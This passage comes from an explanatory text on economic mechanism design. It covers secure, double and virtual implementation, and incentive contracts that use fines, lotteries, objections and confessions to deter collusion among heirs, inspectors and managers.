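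Secure implementation is even harder in voting without payments. Suppose three people choose a point on a line, and each has one ideal point and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. Choosing the median of their reported ideals is strategy-proof. But if all three want 22 and all report 18, no one can move the median alone. Saijo and colleagues prove that in this setting only a dictatorship, or a function that ignores the votes, can be securely implemented. A rule that allows several outcomes can avoid dictatorship, for example by letting anyone veto a change, but it must sometimes allow an inefficient outcome.

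Dividing a good is an intermediate case. With payments, the principal can securely divide a cake to maximise its total value if it is never best to give one person everything. If giving one person everything could be best, one agent can exaggerate his value and take the whole cake while the others claim to want almost none of it, much as Ben did in the auction.

Hagiwara (2023), in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex-Post Equilibria with Private Values*, studies a less demanding combination and finds the exact condition for implementing a function in both dominant strategies and ex post equilibrium. In an *ex post equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best reply whatever the others' private information is, as long as the others follow their equilibrium strategies. Hagiwara's condition is stronger than strategy-proofness and weaker than the condition for secure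 implementation.

Where a secure mechanism exists, it seems the best choice in theory, and Saijo and colleagues report that participants in their experiments used dominant strategies more often when the mechanism was secure. But a principal who has to hire one candidate, approve one project or sell one object will usually have to use another kind of mechanism.

### Can the principal carry out the punishment?

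None of the secure mechanisms above needs a punishment outcome, but most of the other constructions do. In theory the punishment does no harm because the agents never trigger it in equilibrium, but in practice they have to believe that the principal would carry it out.

This is easiest to believe when the punishment does her little harm. An employer who withholds a bonus keeps the money. But closing a whole programme because three inspectors sent odd messages would hurt the employer as much as the inspectors, and the inspectors know that. The estate is somewhere between these cases. The executor gains nothing by keeping the land, and withholding it harms the people she is supposed to serve.

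Suppose the heirs expect the executor to relent and split any withheld property equally. Clara prefers land and David prefers cash, so David is due a third of the estate, worth 60,000 to him. Clara reports honestly. David claims that she prefers cash and offers her a tenth of everything. Under the rules neither gets anything, because Clara's proposed share is worth far more than a tenth of the estate. But when the executor relents, David gets half, worth 90,000 to him. He gains 30,000 by lying, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

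A better-chosen punishment can't solve this problem if the agents can always renegotiate until nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A common punishment is worse for every agent than the wanted outcome, so they would all gain by abandoning it. They might settle on some outcome other than the wanted one, but it can't be worse for all of them, because they would then renegotiate again.

One remedy is to have somebody benefit from the punishment, so that they will resist undoing it. The executor could promise any withheld property to a charity, which would have no reason to return it, although the heirs might try to buy it back. With three or more agents, she can also punish one by paying the others. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that with only two agents, renegotiation can make implementation much harder.

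Maskin's original pairing of Nash and strong Nash equilibrium is useful when agents might plan a joint deviation before they report. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, when two or more agents divide goods, a mechanism can doubly implement any monotonic and efficient rule in Nash and strong Nash equilibrium, provided the rule never leaves anyone with nothing. This holds even if members of a group can trade goods among themselves afterwards.

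Honest mistakes are a separate problem, which a credible threat makes worse. If each heir has a 2% chance of filling in the form incorrectly, about 4% of estates will have at least one incorrect form, and an error can leave one or both heirs with nothing. The executor could let the heirs correct their forms, but she would then need a way to tell a mistake from a failed lie.

Shin and Suh (1997), in *Double implementation by a simple game form in the commons problem*, looked for rules for sharing a common resource. They required that participation be voluntary, that people announce only quantities and that the mechanism waste nothing. They identified a class of solutions that such mechanisms can doubly implement.

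## Can finite rules and payments replace the integer game?

The tests added to the inspectors' mechanism kept its integer game, but a principal who can draw lots and charge fines doesn't need one. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, proved that with three or more agents, a finite mechanism can implement almost any social choice function as closely as she likes, even if the agents randomise. They assume that agents repeatedly delete *strictly* dominated messages.

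### A decision in a thousand pieces

A simplified version for the three inspectors shows how this works. Suppose that no change of outcome is worth more than 10,000 to any inspector. Inspector 1 prefers a retest to deployment only if the system is faulty, and getting his way on that choice is worth at least 2,000 to him in either state. The principal hands out a form with these rules:

1. Inspector 1 says whether he would rather have deployment or a retest. With probability 1%, the principal simply does what he says. His answer also sets a *benchmark*, which is "faulty" if he chose the retest and "sound" otherwise.
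2. Each inspector writes "sound" or "faulty" in each of 1,000 numbered boxes. In the other 99% of cases, the principal picks a box at random and follows the majority in that box.
3. An inspector pays 15 if he departs from the benchmark in some box and no colleague has departed from it in an earlier one. He also pays 0.01 for every box in which he contradicts both colleagues.

Suppose the system is faulty. If inspector 1 falsely asks for deployment under rule 1, he loses at least 20 (1% of 2,000) and avoids at most one fine of 15. The false answer is therefore strictly dominated, and everyone can work out that the benchmark is "faulty".

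An inspector who writes "sound" in box 1 is certain to pay 15. If a colleague has also written "sound" there, he can save the 15 by switching to "faulty", because the colleague will then have departed before him. The switch costs him at most his influence over one box, worth 10,000/1,000 = 10, and perhaps 0.01 for contradicting both colleagues. If neither colleague has written "sound", his own "sound" doesn't affect the decision and costs him at least 0.01. Writing "faulty" is better either way. Once everyone has ruled out "sound" in box 1, the same argument applies to box 2, and so on up to box 1,000, until only honest forms are left. The argument also covers randomised strategies, because no Nash equilibrium gives any probability to a message that agents delete in this way.

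The numbers have to satisfy two inequalities:

cost of a false first answer > fine > (value of the whole decision ÷ number of boxes) + small fine

In the example, this is 20 > 15 > 10 + 0.01. An inspector's fines cannot exceed 15 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 25, although the decision may be worth 10,000 to him. Instead of charging money, the principal can slightly raise the probability of an outcome the inspector dislikes.

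Small fines require a long form. With a 1% lottery, the fine has to be below 20, so each box must be worth less than 20 and she needs more than 500 boxes. If she cut the lottery to 0.1%, the fine would have to be below 2 and she would need more than 5,000 boxes.

### What "virtual" implementation gives up

This is *virtual* implementation, which *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Sen and Abreu, 1991) defines as having, for every margin of error above zero, a mechanism whose only equilibrium outcome is within that margin of the wanted one. In the example, the principal holds back a faulty system 99% of the time and orders a pointless retest the other 1%, even though everybody has been honest. She has to go through with the retest because if the inspectors thought she would skip it, inspector 1 would have no reason to answer the first question honestly, and everything else on the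 form depends on that answer.

The lottery has to include outcomes that the agents rank differently in different states. A 1% chance of a retest is harmless, but the outcomes the lottery needs might be ones the principal can't accept even one time in a thousand.

In return, the desired rule no longer has to satisfy Maskin monotonicity. The energy authority's rule, which chooses oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, fails that condition. Suppose the authority instead accepts a lottery in state 1 with a 99% chance of oil and a 1% chance of coal. Alice prefers coal to nuclear power in state 1 but nuclear power to coal in state 2, so she ranks this lottery above "99% oil, 1% nuclear power" in state 1 and below it in state 2. This reversal allows the authority to choose nuclear power in state 2 without violating monotonicity, so the small change is enough to make the rule monotonic.

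### How many steps ahead do people think?

Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal objected to the long chain of deletions, and the example shows why. Suppose inspector 3 plans to write "sound" in all 1,000 boxes. Inspector 1's best reply is to write "faulty" in box 1, which saves him the fine, and "sound" in the other 999. If inspector 3 foresees this, he does best to start lying in box 3. Each further step of reasoning makes only one more box honest. Two inspectors who thought ten steps ahead would still call the system sound in about 990 boxes, and the principal would deploy it about 98% of the time.

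In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992), Abreu and Matsushima replied that this kind of repeated reasoning is already accepted in conventional decision theory. They added that the paradoxes about everyone knowing that everyone is rational don't apply, because the agents all report at once. Their reply defends the logic but doesn't show that people will carry out a thousand steps of it. Experimenters have since tested whether they do.

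Two later papers change the procedure. Glazer and Perry (1994), in *Virtual Implementation In Backwards Induction*, let the agents move in turn, so that each can reason backwards from the last move. Their mechanism therefore can't be defended on the ground that everybody reports at once. Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, study agents with private information. Their mechanisms need only two rounds of deletion and use small message sets that stay the same size however close the approximation, but the result requires "separability" conditions on the environment.

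### Removing the error

A monotonic rule can be implemented without the 1% error. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) proved that if the principal can use lotteries and payments, a finite mechanism can fully implement a social choice function in Nash equilibrium exactly when the function is Maskin monotonic. The result holds with as few as two agents and covers equilibria in which agents randomise. The principal uses the lottery only after reports that never occur in equilibrium, so she always gets the outcome she wants and nobody pays a fine.

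Clara and David's estate fits their setting, since the heirs value cash at face value and the executor's rule is monotonic. As before, an heir who alone prefers land should get two-thirds of everything, and otherwise each should get half. Each heir answers two questions. Question A asks only about the heir's own taste, and question B asks for a description of both tastes. The executor tosses a coin to decide whose description to use. If the coin picks David's, the rules are:

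1. If the two descriptions match, and Clara's answer to A agrees with what David wrote about her, she carries out the division for that description.
2. Otherwise there is a 1% chance that she withholds the estate, except for a consolation prize to one heir chosen at random. The prize is a hectare if the heir's answer to A was "land" and 10,000 if it was "cash". In the other 99% of cases she follows David's description, but if Clara's answer to A contradicts it, Clara also makes an exchange with David. She sells him a hectare for 15,000 if he described her as preferring land, and buys one for 10,000 if he described her as preferring cash.

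If the coin picks Clara's description, the same rules apply with the names exchanged. Fines apply whichever way the coin falls. If the two descriptions of Clara's taste differ, Clara pays 300,000, which is more than any change in her share could be worth. David receives this money if his description of her taste matches her answer to A, and otherwise he pays 300,000 too. If the descriptions of David's taste differ, the same fines apply with the names exchanged.

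Suppose both heirs prefer cash, but both describe Clara as preferring land. If she answers A honestly and the coin picks David's description, she sells a hectare worth 5,000 to her for 15,000, a gain that easily outweighs the 1% risk. Her honesty makes the consolation prize possible, so David now has a reason to answer A honestly too. David also knows that Clara has answered "cash", so he can change his description of her to match and collect 300,000. Clara then has to describe herself as preferring cash to avoid the fine, which ends the joint lie.

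The general proof has the same structure. An honest answer to A is strictly better whenever the answer might affect the outcome, so an agent can lie in A only if the descriptions always match and nobody ever challenges them. Suppose the agents agree on a false description that leads to an unwanted outcome. By monotonicity, somebody gains by challenging it. Everyone's answer to A might then affect the outcome, so everyone answers A honestly. Honest answers to A in turn force honest descriptions, a step that Chen and colleagues call "contagion of truth". This contradicts the assumption that the agents agree on a false description, so no such equilibrium exists.

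The mechanism is finite and all its Nash equilibria give the one desired outcome, so it also achieves double implementation. For agents who can pay fines, it achieves the same thing as Tatamitani's and Yamato's results, but with eight possible messages per heir instead of an integer game with no upper limit.

Question A is needed only because agents may randomise. If there were three or more agents and they never randomised, the principal could simply ask each of them to report the state. If one agent dissented from an otherwise unanimous report, the principal would heavily fine the *next* agent on her list, who would then prefer to join the dissenter. Chen and colleagues show that this removes every bad equilibrium in which no agent randomises but, like a modulo game, leaves some in which agents do.

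Payments or something like them are also necessary in general. Chen and colleagues cite Jackson's example of a monotonic rule with two agents and four alternatives. Every finite mechanism that implements the rule when agents don't randomise also has a bad equilibrium in which they do. Even very small payments out of equilibrium solve the problem in that example.

### Making the fines smaller

Clara may not have 300,000, and threatening to take money she doesn't have won't influence her. Chen and colleagues therefore reuse the thousand boxes. Each agent gives H copies of the description, and each copy controls only a small part of the outcome. Let η be the most that a change of outcome could be worth and τ the largest total fine the principal wants to charge. The fine for being the first to depart must be more than η/H, and they set it below τ/3, so H must be greater than 3η/τ. If η is 300,000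 and τ is 300, each agent must fill in more than 3,000 copies.

This version requires at least three agents and a rule that is monotonic even without payments. It also works for two agents if some outcome is worst for both in every state. The executor has such an outcome because she can withhold the whole estate.

### Agents who learn from regret

Nash equilibrium is still a demanding assumption about how agents behave. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, want a mechanism that works for people who merely adjust to experience. In a *correlated equilibrium*, each agent receives a signal recommending an action, as drivers do at a traffic light, and none gains by disobeying it. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that when agents follow a simple rule based on regret, their long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.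 Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but there can be many others, so the designer has more equilibria to rule out.

In the mechanism of Banerjee and colleagues, each agent reports the whole state twice, once as a claim that the principal may act on and once to check claims. By monotonicity, a false claim that leads to an unwanted outcome gives some agent a reason to challenge it. If that is another agent, the claimant pays a fine of twice the most that any change of outcome could be worth. The harder case is a claim that only the claimant himself has a reason to challenge. A very small fine then makes the other agents describe his preferences correctly in their checking reports. Those descriptions contradict his claim, so he pays a large fine in this case too. These arguments hold for an agent who knows only his own signal, so in every correlated equilibrium the outcome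 is the desired one and nobody pays a fine. The result covers all monotonic functions and no others.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the mechanism is finite. The abstract calls it finite, but a later passage calls it "infinite". The version defined for social choice functions is finite because each agent only reports the state twice. In the estate example, each heir would have 4 × 4 = 16 messages. The version for rules with several wanted outcomes is infinite because each agent also bets on whether a colleague will contradict himself, by naming any number from 0 to 1. The end of the proof for functions mentions these bets too, although that mechanism has none, so that passage seems to be left over from the other version. The proof needs tidying up before anyone relies on it.

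The simulations use a buyer who values an object at 12 or 20 and a seller whose cost is 2 or 8. The price should be 6 if the value and the cost are both low, and 10 otherwise. Banerjee and colleagues set the value at 12 and the cost at 8. Both traders started by choosing messages at random, then favoured messages that would have earned them more in the past. They settled on truthful messages after about 200 rounds. With the 2022 mechanism of Chen and colleagues, they typically took 2,500 rounds or more and paid much more in fines before settling. A virtual version, in which the lotteries were always active, took about 5,000 rounds.

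These figures are encouraging about speed, but they cover only one of the four states. The price rule also isn't monotonic, so no mechanism can implement it in all four. Suppose the value is 12 and the cost is 2, so the price should be 6, but both traders report a cost of 8 and trade at 10. The buyer has the same preferences in the true and the reported state, so only the seller could challenge the report. He would need an offer that he prefers to selling one unit at 10, but that a seller with a cost of 8 wouldn't prefer. Because his cost is lower by 6 per unit, that offer would have to involve selling more than one unit, and there is only one.

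There is also a gap between the learning rule and the theorem. The paper's rule compares each message with everything the agent has done so far. Learning of this kind is guaranteed to reach only the set of *coarse* correlated equilibria, which is larger than the set of correlated equilibria. To guarantee reaching a correlated equilibrium, an agent has to check, for each message he has sent, whether another would have done better in the rounds when he sent it. Both kinds of learning also need many rounds with the same state, but an executor divides an estate only once.

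### When the agents don't know the state

In all three mechanisms the agents know the whole state. Whitmeyer considers agents with private information, and first shows what the principal loses by using only direct mechanisms.

His converse to the revelation principle, that direct mechanisms are always good enough only for a principal who counts on her favourite equilibrium, covers many ways of judging a mechanism. She may give it any overall value between her payoffs in its worst and best equilibria, as long as the value changes continuously with the equilibrium payoffs. In his simplest example, two agents each have one of two equally likely types, and the principal wants the outcome to match both types. The table shows what an agent earns, depending on his own message and his colleague's:

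| | Colleague is truthful | Colleague lies | Colleague says C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Lie** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **C** | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Without the message C, there are two equilibria, one where both agents tell the truth and one where both lie. When C is available, it is better than lying in every column, and once lying is ruled out, truth is better than C, so honesty is the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism can't do the same, because it has exactly one message per type, and the principal needs all of them to match the outcome to the types. If she gives any weight to the bad equilibrium, she does better with the extra message.

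A designer who can use payments can do without the integer game. Whitmeyer assumes that agents' types are independent, each agent's preferences depend only on his own type, and payments are unlimited. He starts from any direct mechanism in which honesty is strictly best for each agent when the others are honest. He then adjusts the payments so that honesty is the only equilibrium, without changing the expected payment for any report when the others are honest.

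Suppose two branch managers, Nora and Omar, can each order a machine. Each needs one with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A machine is worth 4 to a manager who needs it and 2 to one who doesn't. Head office charges a manager 5 if only that manager orders, and charges each manager 1 if both order. If Omar is honest, Nora expects to pay 3 for a machine, so she orders only if she needs one. If Omar always orders, she would pay 1, so she always orders too. If he never orders, she would pay 5, so she never orders either. The same reasoning applies to Omar, so it is an equilibrium for both to be honest, for both to always order, or for both to never order.

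To make the adjustment, take each manager's report, count an order as 1 and no order as 0, and subtract the honest frequency of 1/2. This gives +½ or −½. Multiply the two numbers, which gives +¼ if the reports match and −¼ if they don't. Head office pays Nora this product times K, and charges Omar the product times K². With K = 4, Nora gains 1 from a match and loses 1 from a mismatch, while Omar loses 4 from a match and gains 4 from a mismatch. The new charges are as follows, with a minus sign where the manager receives money:

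| | Nora pays | Omar pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both order | 0 | 5 |
| Only Nora orders | 6 | −4 |
| Only Omar orders | 1 | 1 |
| Neither orders | −1 | 4 |

If Omar is honest, Nora still pays (0 + 6)/2 = 3 on average if she orders and (1 − 1)/2 = 0 if she doesn't. The same is true for Omar if Nora is honest, so honesty remains an equilibrium.

The other equilibria disappear because the managers now want opposite things. Suppose Nora orders more than half the time. She must then sometimes order without needing a machine, which benefits her only if Omar also orders more than half the time. But if Nora orders that often, Omar never orders without a need, because he wants to avoid matching her. He therefore orders at most half the time, which is a contradiction. If Nora orders less than half the time, the same argument works in reverse. She must therefore order exactly half the time, and then honesty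 is the best reply for both managers.

With more types or agents, Whitmeyer sets aside one reference report for each agent and pairs the remaining reports across agents, using each at most once. Each pair gets a product like Nora and Omar's, added to one agent's payoff and subtracted from the other's. If the agents cared only about these products, each could guarantee himself zero by sending his reports with their honest frequencies. Since the payoffs add up to zero, everybody gets zero in equilibrium, which requires the paired reports to occur with their honest frequencies. Any reports left without a partner belong to a single agent. His adjustment grows with K and everyone else's with K², so for a large enough K he can't lie in equilibrium either. The proof doesn't include a bound on how large K must be.

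That matters because a large K makes the mechanism sensitive to the probabilities. Suppose each manager needs a machine 60% of the time, but head office still uses 1/2. Honesty would still be an equilibrium under the original charges, but not under the new ones. If Nora is honest, Omar expects to gain 4 − (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6 by ordering a machine he needs, and 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 by not ordering it, so he lies. With K = 4, Omar will still be honest if head office's estimate of how often Nora needs a machine is off by up to about 8 percentage points. With K = 10, the limit is only about 1 point.

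### Choosing between them

The four mechanisms differ in what they demand of the agents and of the principal:

| | Messages | Payments | What agents know | Behaviour assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abreu and Matsushima | At least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ per inspector, and more for a smaller error | Small fines, never paid by honest agents | The whole state | Repeated deletion of strictly dominated messages |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 per heir, or thousands of copies with small fines | Fines above the value of the outcome, never paid in equilibrium | The whole state | Nash equilibrium |
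| Banerjee and colleagues | 16 per heir | Fines up to twice the value of the outcome, never paid in equilibrium | The whole state, though learners need only their own payoffs | Correlated equilibrium |
| Whitmeyer | 2 per manager | No upper limit, and honest agents pay too | Their own type and the probabilities of the others' | Bayesian Nash equilibrium |

Whitmeyer's mechanism is the only one of the four for agents who don't know each other's types, and its forms are the shortest. But Omar can truthfully report that he needs nothing and still have to pay 4. Head office also has to know the probabilities well, whereas the other three don't use them.

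For agents who do know the state, the main choice is between long forms and large fines, and honest mistakes are a reason to prefer long forms. If David has a 2% chance of accidentally describing Clara wrongly, Clara faces an expected fine of 6,000 (2% of 300,000) for his mistake, even if she is honest. An inspector who fills in a thousand boxes will probably make more mistakes, but they can't cost him more than 25 in fines.

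## How have these methods been used to supervise employees and contractors?

Economists have used these methods mostly in theoretical work, to design better pay contracts, and accounting researchers have looked for existing practices that resemble the results. Much of this work builds on *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents* (Demski and Sappington, 1984). In that paper's model, two agents each know how difficult their own working conditions are, while the principal sees only each agent's output. The conditions are correlated, so the principal can use one agent's output to check the other's.

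### Two workshops

Suppose Ruth and Tom run workshops for the same company. Each workshop is equally likely to have easy or hard conditions, and there is an 80% chance that both have the same conditions. Each manager knows only the conditions in his or her own workshop. Head office wants a large batch (2 units) from a workshop with easy conditions and a small batch (1 unit) from one with hard conditions. In easy conditions, a small batch takes an effort of 1 and a large batch takes 4. In hard conditions, they take 4 and 16. A manager's satisfaction is the square root of pay, minus effort, so both managers dislike risk. Either could get a satisfaction of 5 in another job.

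The cheapest contract that makes honesty an equilibrium pays as follows:

| Own batch | Colleague's batch is small | Colleague's batch is large |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 100 | 25 |
| **Large** | 81 | 81 |

Producing a small batch amounts to claiming that conditions are hard. Head office pays less for a small batch when the colleague produces a large one, because that casts doubt on the claim. If Tom is honest and Ruth has hard conditions, a small batch gives her 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 4 = 5, just enough to keep her. If she has easy conditions, a large batch gives her 9 − 4 = 5. She gains nothing by pretending that conditions are hard, since that would give her 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 5.

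But the managers can also both make small batches all the time. Each then gets a certain 100, which gives a satisfaction of 9 in easy conditions and 6 in hard ones. Neither wants to go back to large batches alone. Head office now pays each manager 100 for 1 unit, whereas when they were honest it paid each an average of 83 for an average of 1.5 units. Assuming that the managers avoid weakly dominated strategies doesn't rule out this outcome, because a small batch is the best reply to a colleague who makes one.

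The honest equilibrium is also fragile. If Tom makes small batches in easy conditions with probability p, Ruth gains 4p by doing the same, so she will cheat if she has even a slight suspicion that he will.

Demski and Sappington's remedy was to make honesty a dominant strategy for one of the agents. Head office could pay Ruth 169 for a large batch when Tom's is small and 64 when his is large, and leave her pay for small batches as it was. In easy conditions, a large batch then gives her the same satisfaction as a small one whatever Tom does, and a tiny top-up makes her prefer the large one. Tom can no longer count on her to cheat with him. But Ruth now bears more risk, so head office has to pay her 85 on average instead of 83.

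Palfrey and Srivastava listed this model among the examples that threatened the usual approach to mechanism design. Their solution assumes that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, and it requires at least three agents, so it doesn't apply to two agents like Ruth and Tom.

### Letting one manager object

Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, found a way to remove the bad equilibrium at no cost to the principal. The principal offers a range of extra output levels to only one of the two agents. By choosing one of these levels, that agent signals how much they think the other is cheating. Lockwood (1997), in *Production Externalities and Two-Way Distortion in Principal-Multi-Agent Problems*, describes this as recruiting one of two otherwise identical agents as a "policeman".

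*Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) gives a variant that is easier to follow. In the workshops, Ruth can object by making a batch of size x, slightly below 1. Head office then reduces her pay to offset the effort this would save her in hard conditions, and adds a bet on Tom's batch. The bet raises her satisfaction by 0.2x if his batch is small and lowers it by 0.8 if it is large. When head office works out Tom's pay, it treats Ruth's objection as a small batch.

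If Ruth has hard conditions, her satisfaction is:

| Ruth's batch | Tom's is small | Tom's is large | Average if Tom is honest | Average if Tom always makes small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no objection) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 6.18 | 0.2 | 4.984 | 6.18 |
| 0.99 | 6.198 | 0.2 | 4.9984 | 6.198 |

When Tom is honest, Ruth loses a little by objecting. When he sometimes cheats, the chance of a small batch rises above 80%, and an objection with x close enough to 1 is profitable. But then she has no best objection, because she can always do better by moving x closer to 1, and at 1 she isn't objecting. Tom therefore can't be cheating in any equilibrium. Ruth can't be cheating either, because if she sometimes made small batches in easy conditions, Tom would gain by doing so too. The only equilibrium is for both to be honest, and head office pays what it paid under the original contract.

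Ma, Moore and Turnbull proved that their mechanism has only one Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which gives the outputs and payments the principal wanted, so she doesn't have to assume that the agents avoid weakly dominated strategies. A unique equilibrium isn't enough for double implementation, though, because that equilibrium might depend on a dominated strategy, as it did when two suppliers both bid 100 for a generator.

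The workshop version does pass this test, because each manager's honest choice is strictly better than any other when the other manager makes a large batch. Honesty is therefore undominated, and the contract works under both theories.

But it isn't bounded in Jackson's sense. In hard conditions, objecting with 0.99 dominates objecting with 0.9, objecting with 0.999 dominates that, and so on endlessly. Not objecting dominates none of these, because Ruth does worse by not objecting when Tom's batch is small. If head office allowed only the 0.99 objection, Ruth would always use it, Tom would keep making small batches, and this would be an equilibrium. The original mechanism also uses a continuum of outputs, even though each agent has only two types, so the proof that finite mechanisms are bounded doesn't apply to it.

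Glover mentions the reply that some real games, such as the game of chicken, aren't worth playing either. He still finds Jackson's objection compelling for anyone who wants to explain existing institutions. But researchers who want to find out which rules can be implemented lose nothing by studying only honest contracts with added messages. Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1990), in *Implementation via Augmented Revelation Mechanisms*, proved that if any mechanism implements a rule in Bayesian equilibrium, then a mechanism of this form does too.

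### Confessing instead of accusing

Glover (1994), in *A Simpler Mechanism That Stops Agents from Cheating*, got rid of the endless options by letting agents confess to their own cheating instead of reporting each other's. He added a single output level, between the two that the principal wants. Here is a version for the workshops, in which both managers may also make a medium batch of 1.4 units:

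| Own batch | Colleague's batch is small | Colleague's batch is medium or large |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 100 | 25 |
| **Medium** | 121 | 36 |
| **Large** | 82 | 82 |

The pay for a medium batch always gives a manager 1 more unit of satisfaction than the pay for a small one. In easy conditions, a medium batch takes only 0.96 more units of effort, so it is strictly better than a small batch whatever the colleague does. In hard conditions, it takes 3.84 more, so a small batch is strictly better. A manager who makes a medium batch therefore reveals that conditions are easy.

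Each manager can work out that the other will make a small batch only in hard conditions. So if Ruth has easy conditions, there is a 20% chance that Tom will make a small batch. A medium batch gives her 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6 − 1.96 = 5.04, and a large one gives her √82 − 4, or about 5.06. She therefore makes the large batch. Tom would do the same, so neither manager ever confesses.

This takes two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies, and each manager only has to trust that the other won't use one. In return, head office pays 82 instead of 81 for a large batch, or 0.5 more per manager on average. It could bring the extra payment as close to zero as it liked by making confession less attractive, but the managers would then have less reason to be honest.

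The method relies on the *single-crossing property*, which here means that extra output always takes less effort in easy conditions than in hard ones. Head office can therefore set a price for extra output that only a manager with easy conditions would accept. General implementation theory doesn't assume this property, which is one reason its mechanisms are more complicated. In *Implementation in principal-agent models of adverse selection*, Arya, Glover and Rajan (2000) connected single crossing to the monotonicity conditions needed for implementation. According to Glover (2012), they also extended the confession method to any finite number of agents and types, and showed that if the agents know each other's types, the principal can get exactly what she wants, provided she can impose large penalties.

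### When the principal can't see effort

Ruth and Tom hid their working conditions, but employees may also hide how hard they work. Mookherjee (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, worked out when an employer should base pay on relative performance, assuming the employees play the equilibrium the employer intends.

An example from Glover's survey shows what can go wrong. Suppose Ruth and Tom now run divisions that can succeed or fail. Each manager's satisfaction equals their pay, minus 1 if they work rather than shirk. If both work, each has a 10% chance of being the only one to succeed. A manager who shirks while the other works has no chance of this. Head office therefore pays a bonus of 10 for succeeding alone, and nothing otherwise. A manager whose colleague works gets 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 by working and 0 by shirking, so both working is an equilibrium.

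If both managers shirk, each again has a 10% chance of being the only one to succeed, and gets 1 on average without any effort. Working would raise that chance only to 15%, which gives 0.5 after subtracting the cost of effort. Both shirking is therefore also an equilibrium, and the managers prefer it. Doubling the bonus would make working at least as good as shirking whatever the other manager did, but it would also raise each manager's expected pay from 1 to 2.

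Ma (1988), in *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents*, showed that the principal can do better, by an amount that depends on what the agents observe. If they observe each other's effort, she can achieve the *first-best*, the result she would get if she could observe their effort herself. The first-best is the only perfect equilibrium of his mechanism, that is, the only one in which every choice is a best reply at every stage, including stages the agents never reach.

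A simple procedure in the style of Moore and Repullo's *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988) shows why observation helps so much. After the work is done but before the results are known, Ruth may accuse Tom of shirking. Tom then pays a fine of 2, and head office offers him a bet that wins 4 if his division succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. Ruth gets a reward if he declines the bet and pays a fine if he accepts it.

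Tom's division has at least a 65% chance of succeeding if he has worked and a 50% chance if he has shirked. The bet is worth at least 0.5 to him if he has worked and −1 if he has shirked, so he accepts it only if he has worked. Ruth expects this, so she accuses him only if he has shirked. Tom would rather work than pay the fine, so he works. Head office can check on Ruth in the same way and pay them both a flat wage, so managers who disliked risk would need no extra pay for bearing it.

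If the agents can't see each other's effort, Ruth can only report a guess about Tom's. Ma proved that the principal can still start from the best ordinary contract and remove its bad equilibria with a mechanism that has several stages. The principal then gets the *second-best*, the most she could hope for when effort is hidden and the agents play the equilibrium she wants. Glover adds the condition that each combination of efforts must lead to different probabilities of success and failure, because otherwise no bet on the results could distinguish one combination from another.

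Head office can also get managers to confess to shirking. Anil Arya and Glover proposed in 1995 that each manager should forecast his own division's result, and Glover's survey applies the idea to the example above. Head office might pay a small bonus of 0.10 for correctly forecasting success and 0.12 for correctly forecasting failure. A manager does better to forecast success if he has worked and failure if he has shirked, so a forecast of failure amounts to a confession.

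If Tom forecasts failure, Ruth's bonus for succeeding alone rises from 10.1 to 20.1. Once she knows that he will make the forecast that pays him best, she does better by working, which gives her 0.08 instead of 0.06 if he works and 2.08 instead of 2.07 if he shirks. In equilibrium both work and forecast success, and each expects 1.08 in pay, about half of what the doubled bonus would have cost. The incentive is so small, though, that someone who disliked work even slightly more than head office had assumed would shirk.

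### Do firms use objection clauses?

Most of the evidence that firms use such methods is that some existing practices resemble them. Glover (2012) cites a 1992 paper by Madhav Rajan that explains some ways of allocating shared costs as giving division managers a chance to report each other. He also compares accusation mechanisms to enforcement cases in which former employees give the US Securities and Exchange Commission evidence about their old firm. Tax amnesties and budget padding look more like confession. In budget padding, a manager submits a cautious budget and then exceeds it, thereby admitting that the budget was too low. These examples don't show how often firms adopt such arrangements to prevent collusion, and most of the practices have other obvious purposes.

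Objections are likely to be few, partly because colleagues usually have to keep working together. If Ruth and Tom are both making small batches, Ruth gains less than 0.2 by objecting. If her objection ends their arrangement, she loses 4 in the next period if her conditions are easy and 1 if they are hard, or 2.5 on average. An 8% chance of one more period together is therefore enough to deter her. Head office could raise the stakes of the bet about sixfold before her losses exceeded her pay, but even then a 50% chance would be enough. Glover likewise associates informing with the end of a relationship, as when people blow the whistle after leaving or shortly before. He also thinks it is unclear how to adapt confession to repeated work.

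The employer also needs to know the probabilities very accurately. Suppose the workshops have the same conditions 82% of the time, not 80%. Honesty would still be an equilibrium of the original contract. But with the objections added, Ruth would profit from betting against Tom in hard conditions even if he were honest, and since she has no best bet, the contract would have no equilibrium. Arya, Demski and colleagues (2009), in *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts*, start from the concern that a mechanism designed for one environment can fail badly in a slightly different one.

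Tacit collusion can also arise for reasons largely unrelated to the pay formula. In an example from Glover's survey, head office rescues its divisions whenever both are about to fail, which makes it safer for the managers to shirk together. Each manager gets 4.75 if both shirk and 4.25 if both work, and both outcomes are equilibria. Paying managers only for success relative to the other division solves this problem, but if they interact indefinitely, they can take turns shirking to make each other look good.

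### Paying the team

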